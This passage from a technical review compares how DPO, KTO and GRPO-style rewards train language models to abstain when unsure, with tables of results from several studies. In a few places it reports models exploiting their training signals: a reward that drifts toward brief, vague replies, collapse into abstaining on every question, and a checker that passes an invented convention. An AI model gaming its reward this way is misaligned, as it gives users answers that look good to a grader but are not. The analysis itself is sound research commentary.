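Factuality rose mainly because the models made more correct claims. Gemma's F1 improved by 40% in relative terms, but its answers also contained nearly twice as many unsupported claims as before training. Only Llama made fewer unsupported claims than before. Omission cannot be the main explanation for the gains, since all three models made more claims after training. Huang and Chen did not measure abstention, but more abstention would have lowered the average number of claims.

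Biographies show the same pattern. Gemma's precision rose only from 57.0% to 59.8%, while its claims per biography rose from 27 to 52, so its unsupported claims rose from about 12 to about 21. DPO on Wikipedia scores cut the wrong claims in Tian and colleagues' biographies by more than half. The difference is poor evidence that DPO is better than KTO at reducing wrong claims, because the models differed and Tian and colleagues ranked responses by precision alone, while Huang and Chen's score also rewards adding claims.

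This reading is supported by one of Huang and Chen's experiments, in which they varied the shares of examples labelled by precision and by recall. The model trained only on precision labels had the highest precision, the one trained only on recall labels had the highest recall, and models trained on a mix fell in between. A developer can therefore make a KTO model more cautious by relabelling the examples, without changing the loss.

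F1 can also rank a model lower even though it makes fewer unsupported claims. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 61.6% and the trained Gemma scored 86.5%, yet 89.3% of GPT-3.5's claims had support, and it made only about 6 unsupported claims per answer, compared with Gemma's 28. GPT-3.5 scored lower because it made only 52 claims per answer. Huang and Chen write that their Gemma model also beat GPT-3.5 on the biographies, but in their table GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% and Gemma 59.8%.

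The checker is another weak point, because much the same procedure labelled the training data and graded the results. In a sample answer about the Hague Conventions printed in the paper, the trained model lists a 1998 convention on the rights of "Visigothic Migrants", which does not exist. The answer's F1 is about 79%, the highest possible for its 65 claims, so the checker must have accepted practically all of them. This answer would count as desirable under the training rule.

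### What each part of the training contributed

Huang and Chen removed parts of the method in turn, using Gemma 2B. The one-round model is the right comparison for the rows below it because those models also had one round.

| Training | Rounds | F1 | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT only | None | 61.7% | 77.4% |
| Full method | 3 | 86.5% | 79.6% |
| Full method | 1 | 77.1% | 78.4% |
| No sentence-level loss | 1 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
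| No general preference data | 1 | 61.3% | 65.7% |
| No factuality data | 1 | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| SFT on selected responses instead of KTO | 1 | 68.3% | 77.9% |

KTO on whole responses raised F1 but lowered precision to about four points below the SFT model's. The sentence-level loss recovered the lost precision. This is the paper's most useful result for anyone training with binary labels, since it suggests that one label on a long response is too coarse to reduce false claims. The evidence is thin, though, because Huang and Chen report no repeated runs and found that the sentence-level loss sometimes made training unstable.

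The second and third rounds added 9.4 points of F1 but only 1.2 points of precision, so most of the benefit of fresh responses came from longer answers. Training repeatedly on the same responses made the results worse. Huang and Chen infer that the responses soon stop resembling what the model would write now. This mismatch matters more for abstention, because the correct label depends on what the model can answer at the time.

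The general preference data also proved necessary. Without it, the model overfitted and often repeated itself.

A cut-off of 0.75 gave a one-round F1 score of 77.1%, compared with 74.3% at 0.65 and 73.7% at 0.85. About half the responses were labelled desirable at 0.75, and Huang and Chen conclude that balanced labels work best. But F1 does not account for abstention, so this result does not show that balanced labels give a sensible threshold for when to answer.

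Another experiment tested whether the training carried over to new topics by using factuality data from only 19 of the 38 topics. Compared with training on general preference data alone, F1 rose by 7.0 points on those 19 topics and by 4.0 points on the others. More than half of the gain therefore carried over to new topics, although all the questions had the same form.

*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces DynamicKTO, a variant of KTO that adjusts the training to allow for the variety of geographical facts and the relations between them. It also introduces a benchmark called GeoHaluBench. The stated aim is to make smaller open models more factual about places, which is again different from teaching them to recognize which places they know nothing about.

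### KTO against DPO, PPO and ORPO

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a paper from the student research workshop of the computational linguistics conference EACL 2026, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO from a common starting point. Their main model was the first LLaMA 7B, after SFT on general instructions. They trained it separately with each method on a mixture of about 9,700 general examples and 10,800 safety examples.

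A much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, compared each reply with a reference reply. The factuality score is the share of replies that it judged at least as good as the reference on that criterion. For summaries, a separate classifier looked for claims that the source text did not support. These are the scores when the models wrote with little randomness:

| Training | Familiar kinds of prompt | AlpacaEval | Harder instructions | Summaries |
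|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 76.1% | 62.0% | 75.8% | 83.0% |
| PPO | 76.2% | 58.9% | 74.5% | 83.2% |
| DPO | 77.9% | 63.4% | 82.7% | 82.8% |
| ORPO | 80.3% | 64.2% | 77.1% | 82.9% |
| KTO | 78.3% | 65.8% | 83.9% | 82.9% |

The harder instructions are based on prompts from the same data set as those in the first column, while AlpacaEval and the summaries differ more from the training data. On the harder instructions, DPO and KTO scored 7 to 8 points higher than SFT, a fairly clear gain. KTO led DPO by 2.4 points on AlpacaEval and 1.2 on the harder instructions. These two test sets have 805 and 533 prompts, so each score has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, which is too large to establish that KTO is more factual than DPO. On summaries, the methods were practically equal.

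For a second model, Qwen2, Janiak and colleagues published the drop in factuality from familiar prompts to AlpacaEval, but not the scores themselves. The drop was 0.3 points for KTO and 6.8 for DPO. A small drop can occur even when both scores are low, so this result is also inconclusive.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 77.6% of factuality verdicts. Random mistakes would largely average out over hundreds of prompts, but a bias towards longer replies would not, and both DPO and KTO made the model wordier. On familiar prompts, the share of replies judged at least as concise as the reference was 66.3% after SFT, 49.0% after DPO and 43.0% after KTO. Janiak and colleagues define factuality for these prompts as accuracy and completeness, so some of the factuality gain from DPO and KTO may come from more complete answers rather than fewer errors.

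The comparison is also only partly matched. DPO and KTO used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, but β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for KTO. Using the same β wouldn't have matched them either, because β plays a different role in each loss.

None of these scores measures willingness to abstain. The judge is told to mark a reply as factually worse if it does not give the correct answer, so an honest "I don't know" would lose to a reference that answered. Janiak and colleagues also report how often each model needlessly refused harmless prompts, but they count only refusals made for safety reasons, so this rate does not measure over-abstention.

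### When KTO labels correct answers as bad

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, included KTO as a baseline in a study of how well a model can retrieve facts it has recently learned. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles, mostly stories, and then applied preference training to 52,582 pairs. In every pair, the better response was a reference answer and the worse was the model's own answer. Finally, they tested the model on 4,609 four-option questions, which it had to answer from memory.

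The model's own answer was factually correct in about two thirds of the pairs and differed only in length and wording. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of these correct answers, and KTO does the same because it treats them as undesirable. Style-debiased DPO (SD-DPO) uses a judge model to find such pairs and reverses their ranking. If *p* is the share of pairs with a truly wrong worse response, the reversed pairs get the weight

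w = p / (1 − p).

With *p* = 1/3, there are twice as many reversed pairs as normal ones and the weight is 1/2, so the pushes towards and away from the reference answers' style cancel at the start of training.

| Training | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Average length of final replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before preference training | 56.21% | 56.21% | 28 words |
| DPO | 56.01% | 54.64% | 15 words |
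| KTO | 56.05% | 54.47% | 2 words |
| SD-DPO | 59.17% | 57.98% | 382 words |

KTO and DPO had almost the same accuracy, and neither improved on the starting model. The differences between them were far smaller than the variation among repeated runs of SD-DPO, which had a standard deviation of 1.75 points at its best checkpoint. Yamamoto and Kawahara used the same data and learning rate for both losses and left tuning each method separately to future work. The comparison is therefore fair, but only at one setting and on data that suited neither loss.

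More strikingly, KTO had shortened the replies to a bare "Answer: B." by the end, even though the better responses to multiple-choice questions averaged 61 words and gave reasons. The worse responses averaged 135 words. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute DPO's shorter replies to the pressure against long answers, which also makes the model less likely to give reasons. The same explanation probably applies to KTO, though they did not test it.

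Response length could make the results of an abstention experiment misleading. "I don't know" is much shorter than most made-up answers, so training that favours short responses may raise abstention without teaching the model anything about what it knows. Developers could check for this by including short wrong answers among the undesirable responses and long correct ones among the desirable ones.

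The accuracy figures cannot show whether a model abstained, because Yamamoto and Kawahara scored only replies that chose one of the four options. If a model had abstained on hard questions, its score would have excluded those replies. Every final KTO reply chose an option.

Yamamoto and Kawahara's main finding still matters for abstention data. Exact text matching labels many correct answers as wrong, as the comparison of matching methods on SciQ showed. KTO would then make the model less likely to state facts it knows. The same mistakes would make the model seem not to know the answers, so "I don't know" would look like the desirable response. With binary labels, the obvious fix is to label the correct answers desirable, which doesn't require reversing any pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not try this.

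### "I don't know" as a reference point in unlearning

One version of KTO does include "I don't know", but for a different purpose, unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a model, for instance because they contain private or copyrighted text. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) tested several unlearning methods on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained models on all 200 authors, then tried to make the models forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

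Their KTO baseline, which they take from earlier work on unlearning, has only undesirable responses. For a question *x* and an answer to be forgotten *y_f*, its loss is

−(2/β) log σ(z − β r(x, y_f)),

where *z* is β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model on the response "I don't know". Standard KTO estimates its reference point from mismatched responses. Here the reference point depends on how far training has shifted the model's treatment of one fixed sentence.

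This does not make "I don't know" a desirable response in the usual sense. If training treats *z* as a constant, as standard KTO does, the loss never produces a step towards that sentence. It only lowers the probability of *y_f*, with a weight proportional to

σ(β r(x, y_f) − z).

Suppose β is 1 and the probability of "I don't know" has risen from 0.02 to 0.40, while that of *y_f* has not changed. If we use the log-ratio of the fixed sentence as a rough approximation of the divergence, *z* is 3.00 and the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.05. The loss therefore pushes less against the unwanted answer as the model moves towards "I don't know". At β = 0.1, the weight would fall only to 0.43. If the gradient also flows through *z*, the loss also rewards a larger divergence on the sentence. It is unclear from the published formula whether the gradient does so.

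Zhou and colleagues measured forgetting by comparing the model's outputs with those of a model trained without the unwanted authors. Their score is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two, so a value near 1 means that the test found no sign of one. They also scored how well the model answered other questions. With 5% of the authors to forget, the KTO baseline did badly on both models:

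| Model and training | Forgetting | Other abilities |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B, before unlearning | 0 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, KTO | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, before unlearning | 0 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 7B, KTO | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The smaller model lost its other abilities without convincingly forgetting the authors, and the larger one kept most of its abilities but did not forget the authors. When GPT-4o first picked out the words in each answer that the model should forget, and KTO acted only on those words, the smaller model's forgetting score rose to 0.98, but its score for other abilities was still only 0.14. At 10%, KTO did not make either model forget, with or without that step.

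These failures are weak evidence about KTO for abstention because they come from unlearning, where the developer lists facts the model already knows and trains it to suppress them. A model that learns to say "I don't know" about a listed author has not recognized a gap in its knowledge. Abstention training has to teach the model to answer or abstain depending on what it knows, on questions no one listed in advance.

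The forgetting score does not require abstention either. A model that never saw the authors may invent answers about them, so an unlearned model that invents answers in the same way could get a perfect score.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to train DPO and KTO on the same abstention data with equally careful tuning. The DPO studies of abstention don't include KTO, and the studies that compare the two losses measure factuality or accuracy. This leaves two opposing arguments untested. One is that KTO should handle abstention better because each response has its own weight, and the other is that DPO should do better because it concentrates on badly ranked pairs.

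A direct test would use one model and one set of questions, sample several answers to each question, and build both data sets from the same responses. At a cut-off of 0.5, both data sets would favour abstaining on the Weghorst question and answering the one about the capital of France. The researchers would also have to treat the three correct answers to the Weghorst question the same way for both losses, perhaps by leaving them out.

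Each method would need the same number of tuning runs to choose its learning rate and β. Each should be tested with and without an SFT term, because Sun and colleagues' model almost stopped abstaining when they removed it. Comparing both methods with SFT alone would show how much each loss adds.

One result per method would not be enough to compare the two losses, because they may differ only in how cautious they make the model. Suppose the DPO model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 24 wrong, while the KTO model answers 60 and gets 12 wrong. KTO's selective risk is 20% and DPO's is 30%, but DPO gives 8 more correct answers. DPO scores higher if the penalty L for a wrong answer is below 2/3, and KTO does if it is above.

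Researchers could train several models with each loss to separate how often a model abstains from how well it selects questions to answer. They could vary the ratio of λ_U to λ_D for KTO and the share of pairs that prefer abstaining for DPO, then plot selective risk against coverage. If one loss gave lower selective risk at every level of coverage, the models trained with it would be better at selecting which questions to answer. If the curves coincided, a developer could get the same selective risk at a given coverage from either loss by changing its settings.

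The experiment should include questions from a second data set, several random seeds, and a new estimate of which questions each model can answer correctly after training. Reversing some of the labels would test Ethayarajh and colleagues' expectation that KTO works better than DPO on noisy data and worse on clean data. Another arm could keep only one labelled response per question, as when users rate single replies with a thumbs up or down. KTO's simpler data requirement matters most here, because DPO would first require finding or generating a second response to each question. This arm would measure how much performance KTO loses with such data.

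## Experiments with rewards for right, wrong and withheld answers

Most of the DPO and KTO experiments so far used offline data. On-policy reinforcement learning can instead score responses the model generates during training, with a reward that depends on whether the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains.

### From a sampled answer to a training step

Nearly all the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. It is a reinforcement learning method with four steps:

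1. The model writes several responses to the same question, often eight.
2. A program or a second language model checks each response and gives it a reward.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The difference is the response's advantage.
4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Many versions also penalize drift from the reference model.

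The table shows the advantages in three invented groups of eight responses. It compares the binary correctness reward with a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Group | Reward | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 correct, 4 wrong, 1 abstention | Binary | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 3 correct, 4 wrong, 1 abstention | Ternary | +1.125 | −0.875 | +0.125 |
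| 5 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | Binary | +0.375 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| 5 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | Ternary | +0.625 | −1.375 | −0.375 |
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | Binary | – | 0 | 0 |
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | Ternary | – | −0.125 | +0.875 |

The binary reward never makes abstention more likely, because it treats "I don't know" like a wrong answer if the group contains a correct one and gives no signal otherwise. The ternary reward encourages abstention when the group has more wrong answers than correct ones and discourages it when the reverse is true. This sets an answer threshold of 1/2, which training applies to the model's current answers rather than to an old estimate of its knowledge.

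Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In the ternary rows, this changes the abstention's advantage from +0.875 to about +2.65 in the group with no correct answers, and from −0.375 to about −0.44 in the group with five. The push towards abstaining on the hard question is a little over twice as strong as the push away from it on the easy one before the division, and six times as strong after it.

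### Why the penalty cancels when every response is an answer

Suppose all eight responses are answers, three of them correct. Under the scoring rule that Terven and colleagues use, a correct answer scores 1 − τ and a wrong one −τ, where τ is the answer threshold. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each reward is c − τ and the group's average is 3/8 − τ. The advantage is therefore

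(c − τ) − (3/8 − τ) = c − 3/8.

The threshold τ doesn't affect the advantages here. A correct answer gets +0.625 and a wrong one −0.375 whether τ is 0.6 or 0.9, the same as under a binary correctness reward. If the scores are instead 1 and −L, a larger penalty increases all the advantages by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference too. The model can learn about abstaining from the penalty only if the group contains both an answer and an abstention.

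Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a formula for this effect. For a group of *n* responses to a question that the model answers with probability *h*, the expected push towards answering is

(n − 1) h (1 − h) × (average reward for answering − reward for abstaining).

The factor h(1 − h) is 0.25 for a model that abstains half the time, about 0.01 for one that abstains 1% of the time, and zero for one that always answers or always abstains. In those last two cases, this kind of training cannot change how often the model abstains.

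An experiment in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. Granite 3.3 2B abstained on only 0.03% of a set of hard mathematics problems, even though the prompt invited it to. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. Training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.25 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer raised accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the trained model never abstained.

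### TruthRL and the choice of reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared binary and ternary rewards on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They trained both models on questions from CRAG, a benchmark for systems that search for documents, and used a larger language model to judge the answers. The table gives the results for Llama on CRAG test questions with documents supplied. For the DPO rows, the shares of correct answers and abstentions were calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

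| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT on reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| DPO, one round | 50.5% | 43.7% | 5.8% |
| DPO, third of four rounds | 57.5% | 29.5% | 13.0% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model trained with the binary reward gave the most correct answers and almost never abstained. The model trained with the ternary reward gave about 4 fewer correct answers and 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, so it scores higher when the penalty L for a wrong answer is above about 0.18.

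One round of DPO on a fixed set of pairs changed little. When the researchers refreshed the pairs with the current model's responses after each round, results improved for three rounds but got worse in the fourth, when wrong answers rose back to 33.9%. This suggests that both the loss and fresh responses matter. It is weaker evidence about DPO in general, because earlier experiments by Sun and colleagues showed that the outcome depends strongly on which pairs the developer includes.

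Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, *a* for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above (1 + *a*)/2. The last two columns give the score per 100 questions at two penalties for wrong answers, calculated from the published shares of correct, wrong and withheld answers.

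| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining works best. But their measure subtracts one point for every wrong answer, the same penalty used in training with the neutral reward. At L = 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining does best and is the only one of the three that scores better than always abstaining.

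The models trained only on CRAG, but they also made fewer errors on three other question sets. The hardest was MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. With documents supplied, Llama's wrong answers there fell from 73.0% to 15.9%, and its correct answers rose from 12.5% to 15.0%. Wrong answers still slightly outnumbered correct ones, and a model that always abstained would have scored a little higher at L = 1.

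The training also depends on the quality of the judge. The published scores imply that when a simple rule-based check replaced the language model as judge, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right, probably because a strict check marks many correct answers as wrong.

### KARL and the abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a ternary reward can make a model much too cautious. They trained the same two models on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions (NQ), a set of real search queries, without giving them documents. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstention always has a positive advantage in such groups, so the model abstained more and more before it had learned to answer better. With small training batches, it soon abstained on every question. Its rewards were then all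 equal, so it stopped learning. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

Their method, KARL, makes the reward depend on the group:

| Group | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one correct answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No correct answer | – | +1 | −1 |

Training has two stages. In stage one, half the questions use this reward and half use a binary correctness reward, which gives no push towards abstention when a group has no correct answers. In stage two, all questions use the reward in the table. These are the results on NQ test questions:

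| Training | Llama: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| DPO on fixed pairs (RLKF) | 28.7% | 40.6% | 30.7% | 24.9% | 31.9% | 43.2% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

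The models trained with binary rewards abstained on 0.0% of questions in NQ and in the three other question sets, which cover trivia, biomedicine and school science. Qwen had abstained on almost a third of the NQ questions before training, so training with this reward eliminated abstentions it already made. This is the clearest experimental support for the argument by Kalai and colleagues that such scoring teaches models to guess.

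For Llama on NQ, the binary-reward model scores highest if L is below about 0.5, KARL if L is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the ternary-reward model if L is higher, though always abstaining beats all three above about 3. At L = 1, KARL beats the ternary reward in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. The exception is Qwen on NQ, where KARL gave 33.5 more answers per 100 questions than the ternary-reward model, but only 43% of the extra answers were correct.

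KARL's reward itself favours answering. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight are all answers, each with probability *p* of being correct. An abstention earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁷, and −1 otherwise. An answer earns +1 with probability *p* and −1 otherwise. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when

p > (1 − p)⁷,

which holds above about 0.20. That is the threshold for a penalty of only 0.25, and it falls further in larger groups. If most of the group abstains, the threshold rises, because fewer answers remain to show that the question is answerable. Gao and colleagues do not calculate this threshold, but it helps to explain why KARL gives more answers, both right and wrong, than the ternary reward.

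Their tests of the two stages also confirm that training needs some abstentions. When stage one used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining and did not start again in stage two, ending with 55.5% correct answers and 44.5% wrong ones. When stage one used only KARL's own reward, correct answers fell to 36.0% and abstentions rose to 50.0%.

### When a model stops answering altogether

Bottman and Oblomkov derive a condition for this kind of collapse. Suppose a correct answer earns *r*, an abstention earns *b* and a wrong answer earns 0. If *p* is the model's accuracy when it answers, training should keep the model answering when

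p r > b.

This is the usual threshold for answering, but with the model's average accuracy in place of its chance of being right on one question. The average matters because the model uses the same parameters for every question. A training step that makes "I don't know" more likely on a hard question also makes it more likely on easy ones, so the model can become more likely to abstain in general before it learns where abstaining is appropriate.

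They tested this on school mathematics with Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, which got 70.1% of its answers right before training, and on six other set-ups that offered a choice between a verdict that a program could check and one it could not. No run above the predicted threshold had collapsed by the end of training. Some runs slightly below it also did not collapse, because the model's accuracy improved quickly enough to make answering worthwhile.

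The experiments by Jha and colleagues fit the same rule, although the researchers did not set out to test it. They trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned −1, and they varied the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
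|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Before training, Granite got about 48% of its answers right and Qwen about 71%. Granite's abstentions jumped when the threshold rose from 0.375 to 0.5, just past its accuracy. Qwen, whose accuracy was above all four thresholds, kept answering. A reward of 0.3 for abstaining is therefore useful for Qwen but makes Granite abstain far too often. The test set had about 100 questions, so each percentage has a sampling error of up to 10 points either way. Neighbouring settings therefore can't be ranked reliably, but the jump in Granite's abstentions is too large to be explained by sampling error.

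Jha and colleagues also tried SFT before reinforcement learning, to make abstention common enough for GRPO to reinforce. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the target answers with "I don't know". On the mathematics problems, the resulting model gave 35% correct answers, 26% wrong ones and 39% abstentions, whereas reinforcement learning alone had produced 66% correct answers, 34% wrong ones and no abstentions. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone scores higher at every penalty for which either model beats always abstaining. When the researchers chose the abstention targets with R-Tuning's method, the model did worse, with 21.3% correct and 33.7% wrong. They attribute this to the large share of "I don't know" targets, about 60%, from which the model did not recover.

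Mohamadi and colleagues had more success with larger penalties. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the ternary reward but deducts λ points for a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With λ between 1 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones.

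At λ = 10, the model nearly collapsed. It abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around training step 80 but on only 10% by step 300, while still abstaining on more than 95% of hard ones. At λ = 20, it abstained on everything and did not recover. That penalty sets a threshold of about 0.95, well above the 85% accuracy of the model trained without a penalty.

The method also worked for Qwen3.5 4B on competition mathematics, with a less sharp division between easy and hard problems:

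| Penalty λ in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Training with a penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors but also lost one correct answer per 100 problems. The model trained with a penalty of 10 produced 25 fewer correct answers and 3.5 fewer wrong ones than the model trained with a penalty of 1, which is worthwhile only if L is above about 7. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to adapt to the penalty stated in the prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and did not match the separately trained models.

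Developers may be able to avoid collapse by making the reward stricter only after accuracy has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on a logic task where the model could earn a safe reward for an unchecked verdict or a larger one for a verdict with a valid justification. Three runs that began with a generous reward for the riskier, justified verdict kept choosing it on at least 67% of the problems that called for it. Runs with the stricter reward from the start did so on at most 47%. The task was not abstention, but KARL's first stage uses much the same idea.

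### How abstention can arise without its own reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) taught models to abstain using a reward with only two values. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the whole response and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" makes no factual claim for the pages to contradict, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer, whereas a binary correctness reward would give it 0.

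By itself, this reward gives no reason to answer. A correct answer and an abstention earn the same amount, so abstaining is at least as good whatever the model's chance of being right. The penalty for drifting from the reference model is what preserves the answers. If β is the strength of that penalty and *R* the reward, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × e^(R/β).

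The probabilities of correct answers and abstentions therefore rise by the same factor, while the probability of wrong answers falls. This increases abstention most on questions the reference model rarely answers correctly. Suppose the reference model answers an easy question correctly 80% of the time, wrongly 18%, and abstains 2%. Removing the wrong answers leaves about 98% correct answers and 2% abstentions. On a hard question, the model might be correct 0.1% of the time, wrong 97.9%, and again abstain 2%. Removing the wrong answers then leaves about 95% abstentions.

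This calculation assumes that training finds the best possible distribution for each question. A real model must generalize to questions it did not train on, and it cannot produce correct answers it has never learned. The calculation also fails if the reference model never abstains, because a zero probability of abstaining stays zero when multiplied by any factor. Chen and colleagues likewise attribute the result to Qwen3's existing ability to express uncertainty and to a moderate drift penalty.

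Their training prompts came from ordinary conversations, and the tests covered PopQA, a set of factual questions, and GPQA, difficult multiple-choice questions in science. The results for Qwen3 8B, some of them calculated from the published rates, were:

| Test and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
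| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

Most of the new abstentions replaced wrong answers. The trained model had not lost the facts, since it was as accurate as before training when a different prompt told it to guess, at 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA. But when it chose to answer a PopQA question, it was still right only 40% of the time, so always abstaining would have scored higher at L = 1.

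On these tests, SFT reduced the average share of wrong answers only from 60.6% to 60.2%, and DPO only to 57.2%, compared with 27.6% for the binary reward. This is not a fair test of DPO for abstention, because Chen and colleagues built their preference pairs by ranking longer responses according to the share of their claims that were correct, without deliberately pairing abstentions with wrong answers.

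The reward can also favor short or vague responses, because they are less likely to contain an error. When the drift penalty was too weak, the model learned to give brief, uninformative replies. Tripling the penalty prevented this, and the researchers stopped training if any general ability fell by more than 10%. Another weakness is that a made-up claim earns full reward if none of the retrieved pages contradicts it. At least in the biography test, the claims the model left out were mostly false. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

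Assigning a reward value to abstention does not always encourage it. On answerable questions, *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know", so guessing is always better than abstaining. On questions that have no answer as posed, it gives 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. These rewards could teach a model to recognize unanswerable questions, but they discourage it from admitting that it does not know the answer to an answerable one.

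### A separate selector that decides which answers to show

Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with leaving the model unchanged and filtering its answers. They used Qwen3 14B and short questions from TriviaQA, with 2,000 for training, 500 for calibration and 2,000 for the main test. They tested transfer on another 500 questions from NQ-Open. The main tests used answer thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which had not appeared in the reinforcement learning.

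Twelve reinforcement learning runs covered four set-ups, with three random seeds for each. In set-ups A and B, each question appeared with the same threshold every time, and training compared responses in groups of four or eight. Set-up C used groups of eight and showed each question at three thresholds. Set-up D used the same prompts as C but always calculated the reward with a threshold of 0.75. Each run was small, with 504 questions and about 12,000 sampled responses.

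For the filters, the original model gave its best short answer to every question. A scoring step estimated the probability that the answer was correct, and the system showed the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. The simpler filter prompted the original model to judge whether the answer was true or false and based the score on the relative probabilities of those two words. Terven and colleagues adjusted these scores to match how often the answers in the calibration set were correct.

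The learned selector used the same true-or-false format, but Terven and colleagues first trained a small set of additional parameters to recognize correct answers. For training, they used 8,000 of the model's own answers, four per training question, labeled by exact text matching. They then calibrated the selector's scores in the same way. The selector received only the question and the proposed answer, not the reference answer or any documents.

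The scores below are points per 100 questions, averaged over the two thresholds.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open: score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained model, threshold in prompt | −14.12 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.86 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| A: groups of four, one threshold | −0.94 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −3.81 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| B: groups of eight, one threshold | −0.12 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −3.56 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
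| C: groups of eight, three thresholds | +0.91 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.25 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
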